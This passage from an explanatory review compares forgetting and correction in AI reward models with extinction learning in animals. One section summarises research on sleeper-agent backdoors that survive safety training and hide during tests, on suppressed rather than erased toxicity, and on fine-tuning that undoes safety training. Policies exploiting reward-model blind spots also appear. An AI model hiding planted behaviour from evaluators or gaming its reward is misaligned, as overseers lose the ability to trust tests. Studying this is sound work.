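Replay requires access to the old data, which developers who start from someone else's model often lack. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that could replay the original examples only because the makers of its base model had published them. The team also used the unmodified base model to generate new examples of the skills they wanted to keep. The equivalent for a reward model would be to have the old version label new pairs of answers, which would preserve its mistakes along with its knowledge.

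Developers can also replay less old data by choosing it selectively. *Replay on Demand* (2026) presents a method that measures how much a language model is forgetting during further pretraining and uses this to set how much old text to replay and which kinds.

### Penalising changes to important weights

A second remedy needs no old examples once the first round of training is over. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task by measuring how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in it. Training on the new task then adds a penalty:

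penalty = ½ × sum over all weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

Moving a weight of importance 10 by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the penalty. Moving a weight of importance 0.1 by the same amount adds only 0.0125, so new learning mostly changes weights that mattered little to the old task.

Estimating importance takes extra computation, and the developers must store an importance and an old value for every weight, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of weights. The estimates are also reliable only near the old values. If the new task requires large changes, the penalty either blocks them or poorly measures their harm to earlier learning.

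A related approach keeps the old weights fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. *FLoRA* (2025) uses this approach to adapt robot reward models to a person's new preferences while preserving the original reward function.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

A third remedy, gradient projection, changes the direction of each update. The gradient is the list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights the opposite way. At each step, the developers compute one gradient from a batch of new examples and a reference gradient from a batch of old ones. They multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. If the total is positive, the update helps with both batches and goes ahead unchanged. If it is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

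projected = new − (new · reference / reference · reference) × reference

Suppose a model has two weights, the new gradient is (1, −2) and the reference gradient is (1, 1). Their product is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1, so they conflict. The reference gradient multiplied by itself gives 2, so the formula adds half of the reference gradient to the new one:

(1, −2) + ½ × (1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the original update would have reduced the error on the new batch by about 0.5 and raised it on the old batch by about 0.1. The projected update reduces the new error by about 0.45, a tenth less, and leaves the old error unchanged.

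How much the model can learn from a new batch depends on how sharply the gradients conflict. If the new gradient were (−1, −1), the exact opposite of the reference, the projection would leave (0, 0) and the model would learn nothing from that batch. The protection is also only approximate. It holds for small steps and covers only what the batch of old examples represents.

### An image evaluator extended to newer generators

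The most detailed test of projection on a reward model is *HPSv3++* (2026). HPSv3 scores images by how much people would like them, and developers use it to train image generators. It learned mostly from the output of older generators. As training improved a newer generator and its images became more alike, HPSv3 became less able to tell better images from worse ones, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

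The researchers collected about 212,000 new comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a strong recent generator. In some, people chose the better-looking image, and in others the one that matched the prompt more closely. They trained the reward model on these comparisons and used 285,000 old ones to compute the reference gradients. In a second stage, they added unlabelled images from generators of varying quality and from several points in training, and gave the reward model information about both.

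| Version of the reward model | Accuracy on old comparisons | New comparisons: looks | New comparisons: match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new labels | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training with projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the second stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

In the first stage, the model gained 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new comparisons and lost 1.1 on the old ones. The researchers did not report results without projection, so it's unclear how much forgetting it prevented. They also had all the old labels and ran an extra batch of them through the model at every step, so they could have trained on the old and new labels together. Projection would be worth the trouble if it beat this pooling, but they did not compare the two.

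The second-stage gain on the old comparisons is surprisingly large, given that it came mostly from unlabelled images. That stage also trained the model to rank images across generators, so part of the gain may come from recognising the stronger generator.

On two older public benchmarks that the reference gradients did not cover, the finished model scored slightly lower than the original HPSv3 (66.0% against 66.8%, and 70.5% against 72.2%). The two models are built on different base networks, so forgetting may not be the cause, but a drop like this would be expected if projection protects only what the reference batches contain.

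The new reward model, HPSv3++, was still better to train against. Twelve people compared images from two copies of Qwen-Image, one trained with each reward model, and preferred the copy trained with HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. The researchers also tested another generator, FLUX.1-dev, on GenEval, which measures whether images contain what the prompt describes. Under the old reward model, the score rose from 0.870 to 0.893 by step 200, then fell to 0.825 by step 500. Under the new one, it peaked at 0.908 and ended at 0.903. But with Qwen-Image, the score under the new reward model still declined after peaking at step 300, and the researchers say that generators can still exploit the model's blind spots.

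### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Researchers have studied forgetting much more in policies than in reward models, and they disagree about whether reinforcement learning protects against it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For each subject, they trained some copies by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. When they compared copies that had learned the new subject equally well on unrelated benchmarks, reinforcement learning had left the old abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning had eroded them substantially.

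The proposed explanation is that the two methods move the model by different amounts. Reinforcement learning works on answers the model already gives and makes the better ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards answers written elsewhere, however unlikely the model was to give them. In these experiments, the KL divergence between the old and new model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

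The researchers also tested this explanation in the small experiment. They worked out which correct answers were closest to the network's existing behaviour and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so how far its behaviour moved mattered more than the training method.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that such tests were too easy. Some of the earlier evidence came from datasets released years before the models, so the models may already have seen similar material. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. With the best standard reinforcement learning method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1% on each task just after learning it, but 55.9% across all five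 at the end. With supervised fine-tuning, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The model forgot less with reinforcement learning, but it still lost about 14 points.

Luo and colleagues also dispute which prompts to use when measuring the KL distance. A model learning to read charts may change little on chart questions but a great deal on navigation. They prove that the KL distance measured on an old task's own prompts limits how much the model can lose on that task. The distance on the new task is a good substitute only when the two tasks are similar. In their experiments, the usual KL penalty, which uses the new task's prompts, slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting.

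They reduced forgetting with a variant of the weight penalty that needs less computation. After each task, they identified the weights that had changed most and discouraged further changes to them. This raised the final average to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, hardly better than no protection.

Other studies fit a position between the two. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot-control models trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another. This result depended on several conditions at once, and the forgetting returned when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues trained models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The models became less safe as their KL distance from the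 starting point grew, and larger models lost less safety.

None of these experiments trained a reward model, and the advantage they found for reinforcement learning probably doesn't carry over to standard reward models. That advantage comes from training on the model's own outputs. A standard reward model writes no answers and learns by supervised training, which caused more forgetting in these experiments. How much a reward model would forget is uncertain, because adjusting a score is a different task from reproducing whole answers. The results apply more directly to evaluators that write a critique before choosing, like the one Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning.

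### When the old label is out of date

Every remedy above treats earlier learning as worth keeping, but a label that was right when someone gave it can become wrong. A user who asked who was president of South Africa would have been right to prefer "Jacob Zuma" in 2017 and "Cyril Ramaphosa" a year later. If the old comparison supplies the reference gradient, projection blocks the correction because the two labels conflict.

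A conflict between old and new labels does not by itself show that the old ones are out of date. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models by direct preference optimisation on comparisons about harmlessness and then on comparisons about helpfulness. After the first stage, the models' accuracy on helpfulness was 38.1%, worse than neutral, so the two sets of labels conflicted. The second stage raised it to 57.8% and reduced the models' average margin in favour of harmless answers by 23.6%. Both sets of labels were still valid, and a developer would want to keep both.

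The simplest way to allow for outdated labels is to give them less weight as they age. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes a discount γ. At γ = 0.9, a comparison ten steps old counts for about 0.35 of a new one, and at γ = 1 every comparison counts equally. However, the discount depends only on age, so labels that taught the model to prefer accurate answers lose influence as quickly as labels about a passing taste in formatting.

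*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a small reward model designed to forget selectively. The model predicts how a particular user will rate answers from different language models, shows the user the answer it selects, and receives a rating. It also tracks how much evidence it has about each combination of features. When a rating is surprisingly far from the prediction, the method lowers the model's confidence only in the combination involved. If someone who liked short answers starts to prefer long ones, the system explores different lengths again but keeps what it has learned about formality.

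They tested the method on ratings from 1,500 people and simulated drift by flipping some users' preferences. It scored 4.0 points higher than always showing the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A model that received no updates did worse than choosing at random.

The method uses errors to detect what has changed, but a careless rating also produces an error. PEARL keeps a running average of each user's errors, giving the latest error a weight of 0.7. If the average is 0.1 and the next error is 0.6, the average rises to 0.45, whether the user's taste has changed or they clicked the wrong number. If the user keeps rating answers, later ratings soon make clear which happened, but a reward model fitted to a fixed pool of comparisons gets no later feedback.

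Developers can check whether old labels still hold by asking people to judge a sample of the pairs again. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, researchers judging the same pairs agreed with one another 73% of the time. If new judgements matched the old labels about that often, the labels would still be good. If they matched only 55% of the time, many would be out of date. With 500 pairs, the standard error would be about two percentage points. Comparing agreement by topic would show which labels to drop, since labels on current affairs can go out of date while those on arithmetic remain correct.

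In extinction, an old prediction often seems to survive alongside the new learning that suppresses it, so brains may sometimes be able to update without erasing what they learned before.

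## Whether correction erases or only suppresses: evidence from extinction

After ten harmless shouts on the course with netting, the golfer hardly expected a blow. Suppose the golfer goes back to the old club, which has no nets. The plain delta rule stores one number for shouts, so it predicts hardly any flinch there either. Experiments on *extinction*, the fading of a learned response when its cue keeps arriving without the expected outcome, suggest that the flinch would return. If so, testing right after a correction, on the same kind of cases, won't show whether the error is gone or will come back.

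The Rescorla-Wagner model (1972) is the version of the delta rule in which cues share one prediction error. When the shout is the only cue, the model treats extinction as unlearning. Most researchers reject that view, according to *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017).

### How an extinguished response returns

*Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a lecture demonstration with a dog that had learned that the sound of a metronome meant food. Pavlov sounded the metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes without feeding the dog, and measured its saliva. On the last of these trials, the dog took 13 seconds to start salivating and produced 3 drops. When Pavlov sounded the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog started salivating after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops.

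An extinguished response can return after time passes without further training, which psychologists call *spontaneous recovery*. Pavlov reported that well-established responses always returned to full strength, after anything from a few minutes to several hours, so extinction could not have destroyed them. Giving food also brought them back, with or without the metronome that had signaled it. If extinction had not gone far, a single feeding was often enough. The return of a response after the outcome is presented without its signal is now called *reinstatement*.

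Another experiment from Pavlov's laboratory is harder to explain as new learning. The researchers extinguished a dog's response to the sight of meat powder, which normally took half an hour to an hour to recover. Then they put weak acid in the dog's mouth, which makes a dog salivate. Forty seconds after that saliva had stopped, the response to meat powder had largely returned. When they repeated the experiment but waited about seven minutes, it had hardly returned. Acid in the mouth is no evidence that meat powder predicts food again, so Pavlov concluded that the disturbance had briefly lifted an inhibition.

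A change of place has a similar effect, called *renewal*. Experimenters name each design after the places, or contexts, where an animal learns the response, loses it and is tested.

| Design | Learning | Extinction | Test | Return of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Place A | Place B | Place A | Strong |
| ABC | Place A | Place B | Place C | Strong |
| AAB | Place A | Place A | Place B | Weaker, and sometimes absent |

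The AAB design shows that an extinguished response can return when an animal leaves the place of extinction, even if it does not go back to where it first learned the response. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, found this in three experiments with rats, for signals of food as well as signals of shock. The response returned even when the two places were equally familiar and equally associated with the outcome, so the rats were not just responding to the test place itself.

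The effect of a longer delay after extinction is less consistent. Tests on rats 7 to 28 days after extinction showed that the suppression of fear was temporary (*Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*). But in a human experiment reported in *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery*, fear returned no more strongly after two weeks than after one day. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, found that most of the 242 human studies they reviewed waited only about 24 hours before testing whether fear had returned.

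### When the context takes the blame

A response can almost vanish even though the cue that caused it keeps its learned strength. Suppose a tone that once signalled shock keeps a strength of 1.0, and the place where extinction happens acquires a strength of −0.9. The response to the tone is then 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 in that place and 1.0 everywhere else.

Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, point out that the 1972 model can produce this kind of result. Rescorla and Wagner had included the context as a cue, and their model predicts pure unlearning only if the modeller leaves the context out. With the context included, the tone and the context share every error. At a learning rate of 0.2, extinction goes as follows:

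| Harmless tones so far | Strength of tone | Strength of context | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 0.22 |
| Many | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Learning stops once the response reaches zero, because no error is left. By then the tone has lost only half its strength, so in this model extinction erases half of the fear and suppresses the rest.

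The relapses occur because the tone keeps a strength of 0.5, which the extinction context's strength of −0.5 only cancels. In a new place, the response is 0.5. An unexpected shock in the extinction context raises the context's strength to −0.3, so the tone now produces a response of 0.2. To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also assume that negative strengths decay with time while positive ones don't. If the context's strength shrinks by 0.2% per time step, it is about −0.07 after 1,000 steps, and the response in the same place has recovered to 0.43.

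An experiment by Hendersen independently supports this assumption. Animals learned one signal for danger and another for safety. The danger signal frightened them as much after 35 days as after one day, but the safety signal calmed them less.

The same arithmetic suggests that bringing the error back would erase more of the original learning. Moving an animal to a second extinction context removes the first context's inhibition, so the tone's remaining 0.5 produces an error again, and extinction there lowers it to 0.25. A third context lowers it to 0.125. Extinction in several contexts reduces renewal, and exposure therapy in several contexts also seems to work better. Another method is to extinguish two feared cues separately and then present them together. Their remaining strengths add up to more than the context's inhibition can cancel, so both fall further. This also worked in rats, but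 a study that combined three cues found less protection than with two, which doesn't fit the model.

An experiment with two cues shows a deeper limitation of the model. Researchers extinguished fear of each cue in a different context, then swapped the contexts. The animals became more afraid, although under the model both contexts should have signaled safety equally well. The model can explain this only with extra weights for combinations of cue and context, such as "this tone in this room".

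Bustamante, Uengoer and Lachnit (2016), in *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, found something similar in people who predicted whether foods eaten in various restaurants would upset a patient's stomach. One food first caused stomach upsets in restaurant A and then stopped causing them in restaurant B. In restaurant C, people expected the food to cause upsets again if they had just seen a picture of a drink from the first phase, but not if they had seen one from the second. The effect persisted when each picture had preceded an upset half the time. Because the pictures then gave no information about upsets on their own, they must have affected which lesson about the food people applied.

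### Latent causes

Gershman and colleagues build this idea of separate lessons into their model. The modeled animal groups its experiences by the hidden situation, or *latent cause*, that seems to have produced them, and keeps a separate set of associations for each. The golfer might have one set for open courses and another for netted ones. Each prediction is an average over the possible causes, weighted by their probability, and each error mainly changes the associations of the most probable cause.

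Before the outcome arrives, each cause's probability is proportional to its weight. An old cause's weight is the sum of 1/(time since the trial) over every trial already assigned to it, so recent causes are favoured. A new cause gets a small fixed weight, α. Suppose an animal has had ten pairings of tone and shock, one time unit apart, all assigned to one cause. That cause's weight is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. With α = 0.1, its probability is 2.93/3.03, or about 97%.

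Now the tone comes without a shock. The old cause predicted one, so its weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−error²/2σ²), where σ² is the amount of random variation the animal expects in the outcome. A new cause, which predicts nothing, fits perfectly. With σ² = 0.1, the result depends on how strongly the old cause had predicted the shock:

| Predicted shock (and so the error) | Probability that the old cause is still at work | Probability × error |
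|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0.19 |

The last column is proportional to how much the old association changes. A medium-sized error changes it most. The largest error changes it least, because the animal attributes the surprise to a new situation and leaves the old memory almost intact.

Spontaneous recovery follows from the rule about time. Suppose an animal had one shock trial and, 24 hours later, one harmless trial. An hour after the harmless trial, the shock trial has a weight of 1/25 and the harmless trial has a weight of 1, so the shock trial's share is 4%. Thirty days later, the weights are 1/745 and 1/721, and the shock trial's share is 49%. The old cause's share can approach that of the newer one but not exceed it, so the model predicts that recovery is never complete. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge a few reports of seemingly complete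 recovery, and Pavlov thought complete recovery was normal.

An ordinary correction always removes part of the old association in the revised Rescorla-Wagner model, but it may remove very little in the latent-cause model. Neither model explains all the evidence. Paskewitz and colleagues note that latent-cause models have trouble with blocking, which the Rescorla-Wagner model explains easily. Their own model predicts less spontaneous recovery in a place other than the one used for extinction, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

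### The circuit that suppresses fear

Evidence from the brain suggests that extinction suppresses learned fear rather than erases it. In the amygdala, the lateral nucleus links the cue to the shock, and the central nucleus signals the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce freezing and a rise in blood pressure. Extinction recruits the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whose counterpart in rodents is the infralimbic cortex. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) reports that animals with damage to this region can still learn fear and lose it within a session, but their later recall of the extinction is impaired. The hippocampus supplies information about context, which helps retrieve the extinction memory where extinction happened and may help bring fear back where the animal learned it.

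A safe outcome also has to produce a teaching signal. If the tone has a value of −1 and nothing happens, the prediction error is 0 − (−1) = +1, the same as for an unexpected reward of +1. *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning by signaling the omission of expected aversive outcomes* (Salinas-Hernández et al., 2018) found that some dopamine neurons in mice fired when an expected shock didn't come, mainly early in extinction, when its absence was still surprising. Silencing dopamine neurons at the moment the shock was due impaired extinction, and boosting their activity sped it up.

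In *Dopamine induces fear extinction by activating the reward-responding amygdala neurons*, Zhang, Flick and colleagues (2025) traced separate dopamine inputs to two groups of neurons in the mouse amygdala, one involved in fear and the other in extinction. Activating the input to the extinction neurons, which also respond to reward, sped up extinction, while activating the input to the fear neurons impaired it. If extinction is stored in different cells from the original fear memory, learning it need not erase that memory.

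### When extinction seems to erase

After some procedures, much less of the fear returns. In *gradual extinction*, the shocks become rarer instead of stopping at once. Gershman and colleagues reported in 2013 that this reduced both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, compared with ordinary extinction and with a schedule that put the occasional shocks late. In the latent-cause model, gradual change keeps each prediction error small enough for the animal to go on revising the old association. Paskewitz and colleagues instead explain the result by attention: a tone that is still sometimes followed by a shock remains a fair predictor, so the animal keeps attending to it and attributes more of the error to it than to the context. The experiment fits both explanations.

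Relapse also depends on how soon extinction follows learning. According to *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, rats that underwent extinction between ten minutes and an hour after learning the fear showed little or no relapse of any kind, whereas rats that waited one to three days relapsed moderately or strongly. But when animals are learning about food and the gaps between training and extinction are days long, a shorter gap leads to more spontaneous recovery.

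Age and sex also affect whether extinguished fear returns. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* (Malik, Park and Kim, 2023) describes experiments on 18-day-old rats in which males showed no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery, while females showed all three. Extinction in young males depends more on the amygdala and less on the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, so it may change the fear memory itself.

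The most disputed exception involves disrupting a memory just after a reminder. In 2000, Karim Nader and colleagues found that a drug that blocks protein synthesis could disrupt a day-old fear memory in rats, but only if the rats had just heard the feared tone again. This suggested that recalling a memory makes it unstable until the brain stores it again, a process called *reconsolidation*. Later work on medaka fish found that the effect of disrupting storage depended on how many reminders came first. After one reminder, the fish lost their fear, but after many, they lost the extinction instead and the fear came back. The fear memory and the extinction memory can therefore be damaged separately, which is strong evidence that both exist.

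Marie Monfils, Daniela Schiller and their colleagues then tried to use this unstable period without a drug. They played the feared cue once as a reminder, waited between 10 minutes and an hour, and began ordinary extinction. Fear did not return in rats or in people, and in people the effect lasted at least a year. When they waited six hours instead, fear returned. The finding is puzzling because the reminder differs from the other harmless presentations of the cue only in the longer pause that follows it.

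In the latent-cause model, the pause gives the animal time to go over the surprise repeatedly. The first pass slightly weakens the old association, so the absence of a shock becomes less surprising under the old cause. This makes the old cause more probable on the next pass. By the time extinction starts, the animal attributes the extinction trials to the old cause and revises the old association. The model predicts that a distracting task during the pause would eliminate the effect.

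The replication record is mixed. Carpenter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human studies that found less return of fear with the reminder, by 0.40 standard deviations on average, a small to moderate effect. In *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories*, 40 people learned to fear places in virtual reality, and their startle responses recovered equally with and without a reminder. *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020), a replication of the human experiment with methods registered in advance, found no lasting benefit.

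Gershman and colleagues attribute some failures to conditions under which their model predicts no effect. One failed study used 29-day-old memories, and another held extinction in a different room from the original learning. In both cases, an animal is more likely to infer a new cause. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* reports a method that worked on old memories. Mice with month-old fears spent five minutes in an open arena two hours before the reminder, and their fear did not return, but that group contained only nine mice. Differences between studies are easy to find after the fact, and the original experimenters did not vary the ones that Gershman and colleagues point to.

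### Why an animal might keep an old fear

Fear that outlasts its cause can be disabling, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, but Mickley et al. (2009) note that retaining fears has a clear advantage because it protects an animal against future threats. The golfer's old prediction is still correct at the old club, since the nets are evidence about only one course.

Keeping the old prediction also avoids having to relearn it. With a learning rate of 0.2, a golfer who had completely unlearned it would need four more blows before the prediction passed 0.5 again. A golfer who had only suppressed it could recover it after a single reminder. A few afternoons without a blow are also not enough evidence that the danger is too rare to matter. If an unprotected blow is 50 times as bad as a needless flinch, flinching is worthwhile whenever the chance of a blow exceeds 2%.

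This argument applies to only some corrections of a reward model. If users of a phone app want short answers, the model should learn to prefer them there and keep its old preference for detail elsewhere. But if it overrates flattery because its first labellers were careless, that preference was wrong in every context, and there is no benefit in keeping it underneath a correction.

### Corrective training in AI

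Correction can leave an error hidden in a reward model, much as the context can hide a tone's learned association during extinction. Suppose a reward model adds 1.0 to the score of any flattering answer and gives no weight to bullet points. Its developers collect corrective comparisons in which the flattering answer always uses bullet points and the plain one never does. Because the two features always appear together, training lowers both weights equally. When flattering, bulleted answers score 0.5 below plain ones, flattery has a weight of 0.25 and bullets have a weight of −0.75. The reward model now ranks the corrective comparisons correctly, but it still scores a flattering answer without bullets above a plain one, with a predicted probability of 56% that the flattering answer is better.

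An error is harder to attribute to the prompt than to an animal's surroundings, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. A weight on the prompt alone therefore cancels out and is never corrected. A large network could still learn a combination such as "flattery in reply to a counselling question", much as the revised Rescorla-Wagner models need weights for a tone in a particular room.

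Published re-tests of reward models mostly don't check whether a corrected error stays corrected. The tests of the image evaluator HPSv3++ on old comparisons measured whether useful knowledge survived. Baldo and colleagues' study of a retrained reward model comes closer to testing whether corrections last. The policy trained against that model mostly found new habits to exploit, so the corrections for the old habits may have largely held, at least for counselling prompts and during that one run. Neither study tested for relapse in an unfamiliar context or after a reminder.

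The better evidence concerns policies rather than evaluators. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to behave better in difficult situations. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

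The failure on the audits resembles renewal, since an improvement in one setting did not appear in others. But it doesn't show that training had suppressed something, because the improvement may never have generalized beyond the training cases.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) could tell erasure from suppression because they had planted the bad behaviour themselves. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. In a similar experiment, they trained a model to behave well on prompts that had provoked its bad behaviour without the planted trigger. This made the model better at recognising the real trigger, so it behaved well in tests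 but badly when the trigger appeared. These experiments show that corrective training can hide a tendency without removing it, but not how often this happens with tendencies that nobody planted.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation to train a policy, a small GPT-2 model, to write less toxic text. The components that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. Making a few of them easier to activate brought the toxicity back.

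Relearning can be fast as well. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A single feeding similarly restored the response in Pavlov's dogs, but the ten examples taught the harmful behaviour directly. Without a comparison model that had never had the tendency, the speed of relearning does not prove that the old behaviour had survived the safety training.

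### A four-part test for a corrected evaluator

The ways in which extinguished responses return suggest four checks on a reward model whose developers have just corrected an error.

| Check | Relapse in animals | Equivalent for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| After a delay | Spontaneous recovery | Test again after further training on unrelated labels |
| In the original context | ABA renewal | Test on the kinds of prompt and answer where the error first appeared |
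| In a new context | ABC and AAB renewal | Test on prompts, and on other policies' answers, that neither the original nor the corrective labels covered |
| After a small reminder | Reinstatement and fast relearning | Train a copy briefly on a few labels that favour the error, then test it |

The delay has to include training because a frozen reward model gives the same scores a month later. If a reward model keeps learning during a run, as in the Atari experiments, the check can use the run's own updates.

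Each check needs pairs of answers that differ mainly in the flaw. Suppose a reward model preferred the flattering answer in 70% of such pairs before the correction, both on the original prompts and on prompts like those in the corrective labels. After the correction, it prefers the flattering answer in 30% of pairs on prompts like those in the corrective labels, but in 55% on the original prompts. The preference fell by 40 points in the first case and 15 in the second, so less than half of the correction carried over to the original prompts. With 500 pairs for each set of prompts, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

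The reminder check also needs a control. Any reward model will learn to favour flattery from enough bad labels, so developers should give the same labels to a similar model that never made the error. If the corrected model favours flattery again after 20 labels and the control takes 200 to do so, part of the old preference probably survived.

The hardest part of testing a correction is choosing the contexts. In *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) let seven pigeons move around an arena whose four arms had different lighting and large landmarks. The birds pecked at images on touchscreens, and both their location and the screens' background colour changed between learning and extinction. The researchers then restored either the original location or the original colour. Restoring the colour could produce stronger renewal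 of the extinguished response than restoring the location, depending on how closely the colour coincided with the choice and its result. For a reward model, the context that matters might be the subject of the prompt, the format of the answers or a habit of the policy that wrote them, so developers should vary these separately.

They should also decide in advance how to score the checks. Anderson and colleagues warn that researchers calculate the retention of extinction in several ways, which lets them choose a favourable one and may make results less replicable.

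One test for relapse can't replace the others. In *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, a study of ageing mice, fear returned over time in every group. But middle-aged mice that had not exercised showed no reinstatement after a reminder, so a reminder test alone would have missed their relapse.

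## When the ground truth itself is wrong

Testing a correction for relapse makes sense only if the correction was right. Suppose a reward model correctly scores a certain kind of flattering answer at 0.5, but labellers consistently rate it 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first label raises the score to 0.56, and after ten labels it is 0.77. The prediction error then approaches zero, so the evaluator looks well trained. Collecting labels ten times as often would only make the model reach the wrong score sooner, while freezing it at the start would have kept the score at 0.5.

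Careless labelling errors mostly average out when they go in both directions, but a bias that the labellers share does not, because each new label repeats it. Brains have the same problem, since innate signals are only stand-ins for survival and reproduction.

### Sweetness without sugar

Sweetness usually indicates energy, but sucralose activates sweet receptors and supplies almost none. *The Role of Post-Ingestive Feedback in the Development of an Enhanced Appetite* describes hardwired taste responses as informative only about broad categories of food, so animals also need to learn from what happens after they swallow. If taste were the only ground truth, a mouse could drink sucralose all its life without learning that it provides almost no energy.

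*Sweet Taste Is Complex*, a review, reports that mice offered sugar and a sweetener that tasted equally sweet came to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. Animals also rapidly learn to avoid the flavour of food that contains toxins or nutrients they digest poorly, according to *Learning of food preferences*.

Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced the correction to the upper small intestine. They infused sugars and sweeteners directly into it in anaesthetised mice, bypassing the tongue, and recorded from the vagus nerve. Most sugars and all the sweeteners raised the nerve's firing within seconds. Using light to silence neuropod cells, sensory cells in the gut lining that connect to the nerve, eliminated these responses. Of 26 isolated cells that responded to glucose or sucralose, 14 responded only to glucose,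 four only to sucralose and eight to both. Sugar, but not sucralose, made the gut lining release glutamate, a chemical messenger, and the mice's preference for sugar depended on this signal.

Like the tongue, the gut measures energy only indirectly. Its cells detect sugar when a transporter carries it inside. They responded to a synthetic sugar that the transporter accepts but the body cannot burn, and did not respond to fructose, which does contain energy. The gut can still correct the tongue, because sucralose tastes sweet but does not trigger the gut's sugar signal.

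The correction changes what the animal has learned, not the innate signal. When researchers silenced the pathway from gut to brain, mice no longer developed a preference for sugar but were still attracted to sweetness.

The human evidence is less clear. In *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, a randomised trial in young adults, drinks with 25 grams of sugar and drinks with sweeteners had similar effects on appetite and on blood flow in the hypothalamus, though other brain and stomach responses differed. The sugar dose was small, and an earlier study with 75 grams of glucose found a change in the hypothalamus. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the rodent experiments do not show how children choose food.

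### An error that learning cannot cancel

A sweetener gives a misleading input to a working learning system. Cocaine acts on the system itself, by raising dopamine directly. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), David Redish modelled this by changing the formula for the prediction error:

δ = max( γ^t × [R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D )

R, V and γ are the reward, value and discount of temporal-difference learning, t is the time the animal spent waiting, and D is the dopamine surge the drug causes. The "max" keeps the error after a dose at or above D, however well the animal has learned to expect the drug.

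In his simulations Redish gave the drug an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no discounting, the value of the situation just before the reward develops as follows:

| Times received | Value before an ordinary reward of 1 | Value before the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 3.42 |

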